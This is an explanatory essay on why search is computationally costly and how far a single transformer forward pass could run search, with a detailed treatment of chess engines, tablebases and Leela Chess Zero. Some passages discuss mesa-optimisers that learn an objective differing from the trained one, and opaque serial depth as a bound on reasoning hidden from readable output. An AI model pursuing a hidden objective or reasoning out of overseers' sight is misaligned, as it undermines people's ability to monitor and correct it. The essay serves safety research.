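# Why search is computationally expensive, and which search algorithms a transformer can implement

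## What counts as search, and why might a transformer be unable to do it?

In computer science, search is a method of solving problems by generating possible answers, scoring them and keeping the best. Route planners, chess engines and scheduling software use it. A search program can be very short, since it needs little more than the rules of the problem and a way to score outcomes, but running it can take an enormous amount of computation. The alternative is to compute the answers beforehand and store them, which makes each answer quick to retrieve but takes a lot of memory. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, does a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces. Researchers have therefore asked which search algorithms, if any, a transformer could run internally, and have looked for signs of search inside trained networks.

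A chess endgame with three pieces shows how the methods differ. White has a king on a1 and a pawn on h4, Black has only a king on c4, and it is White's move. White wins if the pawn reaches h8 and becomes a queen, but the game is a draw if the black king catches the pawn first.

A searching program begins by listing White's four legal moves, three by the king and one by the pawn. It then lists Black's replies to each, up to eight of them, then White's moves after each reply, and so on. Seven moves deep, counting each player's move separately, it reaches positions where White has a queen and Black cannot take it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how such a program should use these positions to choose a move. It scores the final positions with a formula that adds up material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight,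 1 for a pawn) and makes small corrections for things like weak pawns. Then it works backward, assuming that Black chooses the move with the lowest score and White the move with the highest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. In the pawn endgame, the same procedure picks the pawn move, because any other first move gives the black king time to catch up.

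Lookup, which means retrieving a stored answer instead of computing it, avoids all of this work. Version 14 of the chess engine Stockfish has a table of answers for exactly this endgame. The table has 196,608 entries, one for each combination of side to move (2), pawn square (24) and squares for the two kings (64 × 64). Only 24 pawn squares are needed because the engine mirrors any position whose pawn is on the right half of the board, so the pawn on h4 counts as a pawn on a4. Each entry is one bit that records whether White wins.

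A human player would probably use the rule of the square. The pawn needs four moves to reach h8 and the black king needs five, so with White to move, the king is too late. If it were Black's turn, the king could step to d5 and arrive in time.

A state is one complete situation in a problem. In chess, Shannon's definition of a position includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long it has been since the last pawn move or capture. An action turns one state into another, and in chess it is a single player's move, or ply. The branching factor, b, is the average number of actions available at each state. It is about six in this endgame, and Shannon estimated it at about 30 for a typical chess position. The search depth, d, is the number of steps ahead that a search examines, which is seven here. Shannon's scoring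 formula is an evaluation function, a rule that scores a state without searching further from it.

The rule of the square is a heuristic, a quick rule that usually points to a good option but doesn't guarantee one. It fails when White's king can get in the black king's way. In Richard Réti's famous 1921 study, a king that is two moves too late still saves the game by making a threat on the way that forces the opponent to lose time. Most search programs also contain heuristics. Shannon's formula combines several, and he expected that someone could find a counterexample to any of the chess principles behind it.

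### One pass through a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero includes a transformer that maps a position directly to a probability for each move, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Leela's transformer has 15 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96.

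Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the others, takes a weighted average of what they hold, and adds the result at that position. The feed-forward block, a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

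Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any point is the original token's vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as the channel through which the layers communicate. It also serves as working memory, since whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. This memory is limited because the stream has only hundreds of dimensions per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of components that read from it and write to it.

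Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears at layer 40 can reach layer 41 but never layer 10, and no layer gets its own output back. In a language model, each layer's attention heads read the output of the layer below at the current position and earlier ones, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. In Leela, every square can read every other.

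One run through the layers from bottom to top is a forward pass. In a language model, it ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so each token of output takes one pass. The new token enters at the bottom, which is the only way a result from the top layers can get back to the lower ones. If a user asks a language model to list ten options, rate them and name the best, the model can spread a search over hundreds of passes even if no single pass contains one.

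### The case against search within a pass

In November 2022 Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous co-author, janus, published *Searching for Search*, an essay from their time at the AI safety company Conjecture. They introduced it as a loose collection of thoughts and confusions. Among the thoughts were four reasons to doubt that a transformer searches within a forward pass:

1. Search takes too much computation. A program that tries out chess moves may be shorter than a book of memorised answers, but it costs more to run, and a transformer cannot run anything that exceeds its budget for a pass. Kees and janus thought that this ruled out many algorithms that rely heavily on listing and evaluating states.
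2. Search takes too much memory. The program has to keep its candidates and their scores somewhere while it works, and a transformer has only so much room for temporary results.
3. Search takes too many serial steps, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before. Since information only flows up, the number of layers caps the length of any such chain, however simple the algorithm is to describe.
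4. A transformer cannot reuse a subroutine from one layer to the next. Layers do not share weights. If a search calls its evaluation function at five successive stages, the network has to learn that function five times over, in five places, and the same problem makes recursion unattractive.

The limits on computation, memory and serial steps are real, but the essay doesn't quantify them, so it doesn't show which algorithms exceed them. In the pawn endgame, a textbook search to seven plies takes seven rounds of generating positions and seven more of passing scores back. Those fourteen rounds might just fit into Leela's 15 layers if each round took only one layer, which is optimistic. A search to 20 plies would not fit, but a different algorithm might get the same answer in fewer rounds.

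The point about reuse is weaker because it concerns what would be hard for a network to learn, rather than what it could compute. It also has an exception that Kees and janus did not discuss. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so a network could apply one copy of an evaluation function to many candidates at once if they are at different positions. It could not then apply the same copy again to the results.

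Kees and janus also gave a reason to expect transformers to learn search. A short program that looks through the consequences of moves could, in principle, find the same openings that a long opening book lists, and a training process somewhat biased toward compact solutions might produce the program instead of the book. But they acknowledged that transformers might be just "a giant bag of heuristics", and thought that the question could only be settled by looking inside the networks.

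Their interest came from a worry about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network also fits, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one the programmers trained it on. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it meets a blue door.

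On this definition, a system's internal structure determines whether it is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, the searching chess program and Stockfish's table both give the pawn endgame as a win for White, but only the program is an optimiser. An observer could not tell which was which from their answers alone. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for what ultimately worried them, a system that pushes coherently toward an unsafe objective.

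### Narrow and broad definitions

The strength of the four objections depends on what "search" means. *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the essay, used the word narrowly, for a process inside the network that instantiates candidate paths, evaluates them and selects between them. If the process has to represent every candidate in full, the objections about computation and memory are hard to overcome for all but small problems.

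In the published version, Kees and janus moved away from this picture, partly because people seldom search that way. A chess player looks for threats and discards any plan that fails to deal with one, without studying it further. Someone planning a long trip knows early on that it will involve a flight and a journey to the airport, almost wherever they are going. A search over constraints like these has far fewer candidates to consider, and the candidates are constraints rather than solutions. An experimenter who looked inside a network only for complete candidate moves could miss this kind of search.

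Abram Demski had made a different distinction, between selection and control, in *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues. A selection process can try any option in a space and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds and scores candidates. A control process has only one path, which has to be a good one. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly a second route to compare, and a thermostat corrects the temperature when it is off. A chess engine does both, since it plays each game only once but selects among many possible lines before each move. Applying the rule of the square is control. Using Stockfish's table is also control, although filling it in took a systematic computation over all the positions.

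Demski gave no formal definition and listed several cases that blur the distinction between selection and control. For instance, as evaluating each option takes more computation, a selection process can check fewer options. In the limit, it has to commit to one option without checking it, which is control.

Rubi Hudson instead tried to write a definition broad enough to cover everything people reasonably call search. Hudson compared three methods. Babble and prune generates options at random and uses the best of them to guide the next round. Gradient descent keeps a single option and improves it step by step. Binary search starts with all the options and throws away half each time. Hudson then drew up a list of ten kinds of substep from these methods: generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing, modifying, merging, splitting and rearranging options, considering the input in a new way,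 and selecting. The resulting definition covers any process that generates initial options from its input and background assumptions, repeatedly uses them to generate new ones, and ends by choosing an action. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between.

Hudson thought this definition covered every case but called it useless because it doesn't specify what to look for in a network. Kees and janus mention the logit lens, a technique for reading off a language model's provisional prediction at each layer, which appears to show transformers forming a rough guess in early layers and refining it in later ones. That arguably satisfies Hudson's definition, in which case transformers can trivially search. Hudson suggested looking for single substeps, such as evaluation, as a more tractable project. Even then, one substep can replace others, since merging two options has the same effect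 as modifying one and eliminating the other.

Here, search means generating candidate states, actions or plans, evaluating them, and selecting among them, which is close to what Demski calls selection. The candidates may be partial plans or threats, and the network may process them in parallel and need not cover them all. But it must consider more than one, and its final choice must depend on how they compare. Lookup and the steady refinement of a single guess therefore don't count as search.

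Look-ahead means using information about future states to choose the present step, and unlike search, it doesn't require comparing alternatives. In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that represents this one line, and plays the knight move because the line ends in mate, is looking ahead. It is searching only if it also compares that line with others. Search can also happen without look-ahead. For example, simulated annealing over the weights of a neural network compares many candidate sets of weights, none of which is a future state.

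An algorithm can combine the two. Depth-first search explores a graph, a set of points with connections between them, by following one path until it runs out and then backing up to try another. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) defines a version with look-ahead of length L, which at each point first considers the unvisited neighbours that are at most L − 1 steps from the target. When L is 1, the look-ahead detects the target only if it is a neighbour of the current point. A larger L lets the search identify a correct next step from further away.

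## Why does search cost so much, and what does a memorised answer cost?

The pawn endgame is easy for a search program because each side has only about six moves to choose from on each turn. Over seven plies, that makes 6^7, or about 280,000, possible sequences. Most chess positions offer far more moves. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average branching factor of about 35, a little above Shannon's estimate.

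With 35 options, a program that looks one ply ahead has 35 positions to score. Each of them has 35 successors, so there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions at two plies, 42,875 at three and 1,500,625 at four. These positions form a tree, with the current position as its root and the final positions as its leaves. A tree with b options at every state has b^d leaves at depth d.

Nearly all of the work is in the last layer. In a four-ply search, the layers above the leaves contain 44,136 positions, which is 3% of the tree. A fifth ply would add 34 times as much work as the first four combined, so a computer 35 times as fast could search only one ply deeper in the same time.

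*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The machine's longer searches in that match averaged 126 million positions per second. A full tree of twelve plies has about 3.4 × 10^18 leaves, which would take about 850 years to score at that speed. Deep Blue covered twelve plies in about three minutes because its search algorithm skipped almost all of the tree without changing the result.

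### Breadth first or depth first

Breadth-first search builds the tree one layer at a time, generating all the positions one ply away, then all those two plies away. It needs the whole of one layer to generate the next, so its memory grows as b^d, like its running time. At four plies it holds 1.5 million positions in memory. But positions in the same layer don't depend on each other, so with enough processors a computer could expand an entire layer in one round and reach depth d in d rounds. In a game, it would need d more rounds to pass the scores back to the root.

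In a game, depth-first search follows one line of moves down to depth d and scores the position there before it backs up. On a full tree it does as much work as breadth-first search, but it stores only the current line and the untried moves along it. That is at most b × d moves, or 140 at four plies. Marsland notes that programs on small computers saved even more space by generating one move at a time, but they could then do little to sort the moves. The drawback of depth-first search is that it visits the 1.5 million leaves one after another.

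The game doesn't require this order. Two processors could each search half of the first moves, which would halve the time and double the memory. Adding more processors further shortens the sequence and increases the memory until, with one processor per leaf, the search is effectively breadth-first.

Iterative deepening runs a depth-first search to one ply, then starts again and searches to two plies, then three, and so on. The repetition adds little work, because the first three searches score only 44,135 leaves between them, against 1.5 million for the fourth. It finds the shortest solution first, as breadth-first search does, but needs no more memory than depth-first search. In a timed game, it also has a move ready when time runs out. Deep Blue used iterative deepening and normally played its current best move when the allotted time for its turn ran out, but it kept searching if that move's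 score had just dropped sharply.

A* is an algorithm for finding short paths, for example on a road map. For each state it has reached, it adds the length of the path so far to a heuristic estimate of the distance that remains. It always continues from the state with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, A* is certain to find a shortest path.

Suppose the goal is ten squares east on an open grid, each step goes to one of the four neighbouring squares, and the estimate is the number of steps left with nothing in the way. Every square on the direct line then has a total, steps taken plus estimated steps left, of ten, and every square beside the line has a total of twelve. A* expands only the ten squares on the line before reaching the goal, while breadth-first search would first go through all 181 squares within nine steps of the start. With a useless estimate, such as zero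 everywhere, A* does no better than breadth-first search. A* also has to keep every state it has generated, because any of them might later have the lowest total, and it cannot choose the next state until it has expanded the last one.

### Pruning and ordering

Alpha-beta is a depth-first search for two-player games that skips moves which cannot affect the result. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves were worth +1, −7 and −6. Suppose the program has scored the first move and is working through Black's replies to the second. As soon as it finds a reply that leaves White with less than +1, it can drop the second move without computing its exact value, because Black would choose that reply or a stronger one. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the limit Black can already place on White's score. The program abandons a position once its score cannot fall between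 them.

The result is the same as in a full search, but the saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program looks at the moves worth −7, −6 and +1 in that order, each is better than the one before, so it has to examine every reply.

In the best case at two plies, the program examines all 35 replies to the best move and one good reply to each of the other 34 moves, which makes 69 leaves instead of 1,225. For deeper trees the minimum is b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1, with one exponent rounded up and the other down when d is odd. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore (1975). At four plies the formula gives 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449 leaves instead of 1,500,625. At eight plies it gives about 3 million, so perfect ordering roughly doubles the depth a program can search.

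Perfect ordering would require the program to know the best move in every position before it searched, so programs use heuristics instead. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with the least valuable pieces taking the most valuable ones, and then tried the other moves in order of how close they were to the centre of the board. Programs can also try a move early if it has just refuted a different line. They keep a transposition table, which stores the scores of positions already searched, in case a different order of moves leads to the same position. With such aids, good programs have built trees within 50% of the minimum size. Alpha-beta helps even without any ordering. In early simulations on artificial trees with random scores, it examined about b^(0.72d) leaves on average, which is 28,000 at four plies.

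These savings explain how Deep Blue could search twelve plies deep. A search to that depth must examine at least 3.7 billion leaves or so, and at its average speed the machine examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Many of these positions were in forcing lines, such as series of checks and threats, which it followed well beyond the twelfth ply. The team estimated that this reduced its search depth everywhere else by two plies.

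Pruning also makes a search harder to run in parallel, because the program needs the score of one move before it can skip parts of the next. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, and at many positions it had to finish searching the first move before it could share out the rest. In tests with 24 chips, Campbell and colleagues measured an 18-fold speed-up in quiet positions but only a 7-fold speed-up in sharp ones. They had only indirect evidence for the full machine, which suggested that it ran at 8 to 12% efficiency and that its 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60. Some of the loss came from uneven division of the work and an overloaded central processor.

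A program can search fewer positions than alpha-beta's minimum if it accepts some risk of error. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several such methods in the 2016 version of Stockfish. In null-move pruning, for instance, the program assumes that making a move is better than passing, except in positions where it detects that every move might do harm. Marsland advised against most pruning of this kind in 1986 as unreliable, but by 2016 Stockfish, a world-champion engine, depended on it.

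Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. Silver and colleagues used it in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Each simulation goes down the tree from the root, favouring moves with few visits, a high probability from the network and a high average score in earlier simulations. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

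The amount of computation MCTS needs depends on the number of simulations, N, which the programmer chooses. The tree may be twenty plies deep in one place and one ply deep in another. The search may never visit a strong reply to which the network assigns a low probability, so a small N doesn't guarantee a good move. The simulations also run in sequence, since each one uses the averages from earlier ones. A program can run several at once, but they then use averages that are slightly out of date.

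The table compares the six algorithms on a tree with b options at every state. It leaves out small terms and assumes that breadth-first search has enough processors to handle a whole layer at once, while the other algorithms handle one state at a time.

| Algorithm | Running time | Memory | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | b^d | b^d | d rounds, or 2d if scores have to return to the root |
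| Depth-first search | b^d | b × d | b^d |
| Iterative deepening | b^d × b/(b − 1) | b × d | b^d × b/(b − 1) |
| A* | b × d with perfect estimates, up to b^d | b × d, up to b^d | d, up to b^d |
| Alpha-beta | 2 × b^(d/2) with perfect ordering, up to b^d | b × d | 2 × b^(d/2), up to b^d |
| MCTS | N simulations of up to d steps | about N positions | N simulations of up to d steps |

Without a good heuristic, each of the exact methods needs a lot of memory, many sequential steps, or both. This matters for a transformer because both are limited.

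### When no ordering helps

How much a heuristic can reduce the search depends on the problem. *Searching for Search (old)* gives a range of examples. On a hill with a single peak, a climber who always steps upward reaches the top without comparing any routes. A maze also has a lot of structure, but it can be hard to tell early on whether a corridor leads to the exit. Of these examples, a heuristic helps least with inverting a cryptographic hash.

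A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, often 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input scrambles the output. Inverting it means finding an input that produces a given output. Suppose the input is a random 40-bit key. A program could search for it in a tree with 40 steps and two options at each, which has about 1.1 trillion leaves. But no evaluation function can score a half-finished key, and a key with 39 correct bits gives an output that looks as wrong as any other. A failed guess rules out only that key, so the order of guessing doesn't matter. On average the program has to try half of the keys, about 550 billion, and each extra bit doubles that number.

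This lack of structure is deliberate. Bitcoin and similar systems require miners to solve this kind of puzzle so that they cannot avoid the work. A flaw in a particular hash function could still give an attacker a shortcut.

Inverting a hash is hard only because it takes so many guesses. One processor can try the keys in order with almost no memory, and because the guesses don't depend on each other, a trillion processors could finish in a single round. An attacker can also do the work in advance by hashing all the 40-bit keys and storing them in order of their hashes. At five bytes per key, the list takes up 5.5 terabytes (TB), and finding any key in it then takes about 40 comparisons.

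### What stored answers cost

Chess endgame tablebases make the same exchange. A tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces (counting kings and pawns as pieces). Stockfish has a tiny one for king and pawn against king.

Programmers build these tables only once, by working backward from checkmate. The program lists every position with the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can give mate in one move, then those in which every move by Black leads to one of these, and so on. After doing the same for Black's wins, it counts every unmarked position as a draw.

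Syzygy is the most widely used format. The size of its tables grows as follows:

| Pieces | Legal positions | Size in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by 90 to 340, because it can stand on any of about 60 free squares and can be one of several types, in either colour.

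Retrieving a stored answer takes almost no time. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues timed lookups in all the endgame tables with three to five pieces in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*. Without compression, the win, draw and loss results took up about 110 gigabytes, and a lookup took 1.2 microseconds on average. The compressed Syzygy format stored the same results in less than 400 megabytes, but a lookup took about 16 microseconds. Part of the delay comes from a small search, because Syzygy can leave out a position's true value where captures are possible and recover it by checking those captures.

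Lookup time doesn't depend on how far away the end of the game is. Tablebases contain forced mates of more than 500 moves, which no program could find by searching forward from the position, and these are as quick to retrieve as a mate in one.

Nobody has a complete set of tables for eight pieces, and the free chess site Lichess described one as not on the horizon. Its 2026 announcement, *Op1*, introduced a partial set that the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky had computed. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. The set takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 TB), and the quickest affordable way to get it from the United States to Europe was to post three hard disks. It contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. A table can therefore be far smaller than the full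 set of states and still be useful, if it covers the states that come up.

A table covering all of chess would be too large to store. In 1950, Shannon considered a dictionary of every position but rejected it because he estimated that there were roughly 10^43 positions. The computer scientist John Tromp later estimated the number of legal positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. Storing even one bit for each would take about 3 × 10^28 times as much space as the estimated eight-piece set.

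Opening books store moves for the start of the game, where players repeat each other most. Grandmasters wrote Deep Blue's book by hand. It had only about 4,000 positions, and the machine checked each of them overnight. Deep Blue also used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to adjust its search, giving a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often and successfully. If one move's bonus was much larger than the rest, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

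Books stop being useful after the opening because games soon diverge. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games. Only 14.7% of the positions in 1,000 games from the following month were already in the collection, and most of those came from the first few moves.

### Evaluation functions and the speed of engines

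An evaluation function is a compromise between searching and storing. It treats many positions as alike, which makes it small enough to cover every position, unlike a table, but also means it is sometimes wrong.

Deep Blue's evaluation function was made of tables that listed patterns instead of positions. One table scored rooks on files, the columns of the board. Its index combined five facts about a file: whether an enemy pawn stood on it (2 possibilities), how well the enemy blocked it (4), whether one of the player's own pawns stood on it (2), how many of the player's rooks were in front of those pawns (3) and how close the file was to the centre (4). The table therefore had 192 entries of 10 bits each. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and a position's score was essentially the sum of the values of the patterns it contained.

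A function like this gives two positions the same score if they differ only in something it doesn't measure. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought 2, had no hardware pattern for bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The team had to correct for this in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met.

Evaluation functions also do badly when captures are unresolved. If White has just taken a pawn with the queen and Black can take the queen back, a count of the pieces puts White ahead. Programs therefore follow captures, and sometimes checks, to the end before they evaluate a position, but this can still fail. In an example from Marsland, a white bishop attacks the black queen, and Black can only delay its loss by putting one pawn after another in the bishop's way. Each pawn uses up two plies, so an eight-ply search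 may end after the fourth pawn, with the queen still on the board, and wrongly treat the queen as safe.

Search and evaluation can make up for each other's weaknesses, so engine designers have to decide how much computation to use on each position. Stockfish and AlphaZero differ greatly in this. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, gave later figures of 60,000 and about 60 million. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The comparison is rough because AlphaZero had four specialised chips for its neural network in addition to the 44 processor cores that each program used. Still, the result is less surprising because extra speed adds little depth. With perfect ordering, each ply takes alpha-beta about six times as much computation as the one before,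 so a program that is a thousand times faster can search only about four plies deeper.

Stockfish has since replaced its handwritten evaluation function with a neural network that takes little compute to run. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs. Stockfish updates the network's largest layer after each move and recomputes only the small ones in full, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a computer benchmark based on the engine. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, about four times Deep Blue's average. Stockfish 19 followed in September. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, which means much of the work behind each evaluation was done before the engine played any games.

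## How much computation and memory does one forward pass hold?

A full four-ply search in chess must score about 1.5 million leaves. Whether a transformer could do that in one forward pass depends on how many operations the pass performs, how many intermediate results it can store, and how many steps it can take in sequence. These limits follow from the network's dimensions, so we can calculate them without knowing what the network has learned.

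For example, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares as a vector of 768 numbers. The length of this vector is the network's width.

### Operations

Most of a transformer's parameters are weights in matrices. To multiply a vector by a matrix, a computer multiplies each weight by a number from the vector and adds the result to a running total, so each weight takes two operations. The computer does this for every token, so a pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. For Leela, which has 109 million parameters and processes 64 tokens, that is about 14 billion operations.

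This rule leaves out the part of attention in which each head compares tokens with each other and averages their values. Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, and each pair takes about 3,000 operations per layer. Over 15 layers, that comes to 0.19 billion operations, just over 1% of the total.

Attention's share of a language model's computation grows with the length of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) lists the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters. Of its 26 layers, 22 look back over only the last 512 tokens and four look back over the whole text. For the last token of a text at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the parameters require 2 billion operations and attention adds about 0.6 billion.

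The figure of 14 billion operations for Leela is probably too high. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the same network at about 95 million parameters, and some of these aren't applied once per square. Leela has a module called smolgen, which compresses the whole board into one vector and uses it to adjust how strongly each square attends to the others. The ordinary attention and feed-forward matrices have 59 million weights, which account for 7.5 billion operations.

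Published counts can also differ by a factor of two for the same network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 12.8 billion operations per position for a similar chess network with 243 million parameters, while the rule of thumb gives 31 billion. Most of the gap disappears if Monroe and Chalmers counted each multiplication and the following addition as one operation.

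Even the high estimate of 14 billion operations doesn't allow much search. Divided among the leaves of a search tree, it comes to about 9,300 operations per leaf at four plies, 270 at five, and fewer than eight at six. Adding up the value of the pieces on 64 squares takes about 64 additions, so if Leela could use its operations freely, it could count the material at every leaf of a five-ply tree, but not a six-ply one.

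### Working memory

A layer can pass its results to the next layer only through the residual stream. In Leela, the stream consists of 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, called activations. At 16 bits each, they hold 786,432 bits, or just under 100 kilobytes.

That is about half a bit for each of the 1,500,625 leaves of a four-ply tree, too little to record whether each leaf is good or bad for White, let alone its score. A three-ply tree leaves 18 bits per leaf, which is enough for a score but not for the position, because distinguishing all the legal chess positions in Tromp's estimate takes 149 bits. Memory therefore rules out a complete list of leaves at four plies, while the arithmetic becomes tight at five.

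Larger networks don't change this much. A newer Leela network described in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) has 191 million parameters and a width of 1,024, which gives it 1,048,576 bits at the same precision, still less than one bit per leaf at four plies. Storing one bit per leaf at five plies would take a width of about 51,000. Using 32 bits for each number instead of 16 would give the older network just over one bit per leaf at four plies, with almost no room for anything else. The network couldn't use all of those bits, because each layer reads the stream by adding up hundreds of numbers at once, and the last digits of any one number get lost in the sum.

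Each layer has extra working memory while it runs. In each of Leela's layers, the feed-forward block expands every vector from 768 numbers to 1,024, and the 24 attention heads compute a total of 98,304 attention weights. Only what the layer adds to the residual stream remains after it finishes.

The argument excludes only a list of all the leaves. It doesn't exclude a shortcut that gives the same answer, and there are several ways to avoid the list:

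- The network could work in batches. Each of the 15 layers might score 100,000 leaves and pass on only the best results, although each layer would then need its own way of generating and scoring positions.
- A search that somehow knew which moves to try first would need only the 2,449 leaves of alpha-beta's best case, and Leela has 321 bits for each of those.
- A rule can replace the tree altogether. In the pawn endgame, the rule of the square compares two numbers and makes about 280,000 sequences of moves irrelevant.
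- The network could follow one line of play, or a few, and ignore the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela processes information about moves up to seven plies ahead. A full tree of that depth has 64 billion leaves, so the network must be doing something much more selective than listing them.

Depth-first search also avoids the list. At four plies it holds only 140 positions, or about 21,000 bits, but it needs 1.5 million sequential steps, far more than one forward pass has.

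A language model's memory depends on whether it uses only one token's vector or also those of earlier tokens. Gemma 3 27B has a width of 5,376, so its vector at a single token holds about 86,000 bits, a ninth of what Leela has for its board. Through attention, it can also use the vectors of earlier tokens, which hold about 11 billion bits at each layer in a text of 128,000 tokens. But in a language model information never flows back to earlier tokens, so each token's vectors contain only what the model computed from the text up to that token.

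### Serial depth

The simplest measure of serial depth is the number of layers, but each layer performs many operations in sequence. The attention heads run before the feed-forward block, and each of these multiplies, adds and rescales numbers several times. It can also be unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

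A circuit breaks a computation down into simple gates joined by wires. Here, a gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding them or taking the larger one, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited processors. For example, adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding up 1,152 numbers, the width of Gemma 3 1B, has a depth of 11.

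A network's depth is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Taken literally, this definition allows lookup tables. For any function of n inputs, some circuit stores the right output for every possible input. Its depth is only about n, but its size grows exponentially with n. If such circuits counted, a network that works through a million steps in sequence could be classified as shallow just because a circuit could, in principle, store all of its answers.

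Brown-Cohen and colleagues close the loophole by allowing only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, meaning that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. This restriction makes little difference for current transformers. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has about 38 million input values at its full context length, so a lookup table would be much deeper than the network's own circuit. The restriction does matter for designs that repeat their steps many times without adding parameters.

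Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model, every token the model writes is readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for four models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
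| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

The 1B model has a depth of 4,490, but it can take fewer search steps than that. Most of its layers have a depth of 169, and 82 of that comes from normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. Multiplying a vector by a single matrix adds another 12, one for the multiplications and 11 for the additions. A useful search step, such as generating the positions after each move or picking the best of several scores, would need at least one matrix multiplication and probably much more. If each step took one attention or feed-forward block, the model would have room for 52 steps.

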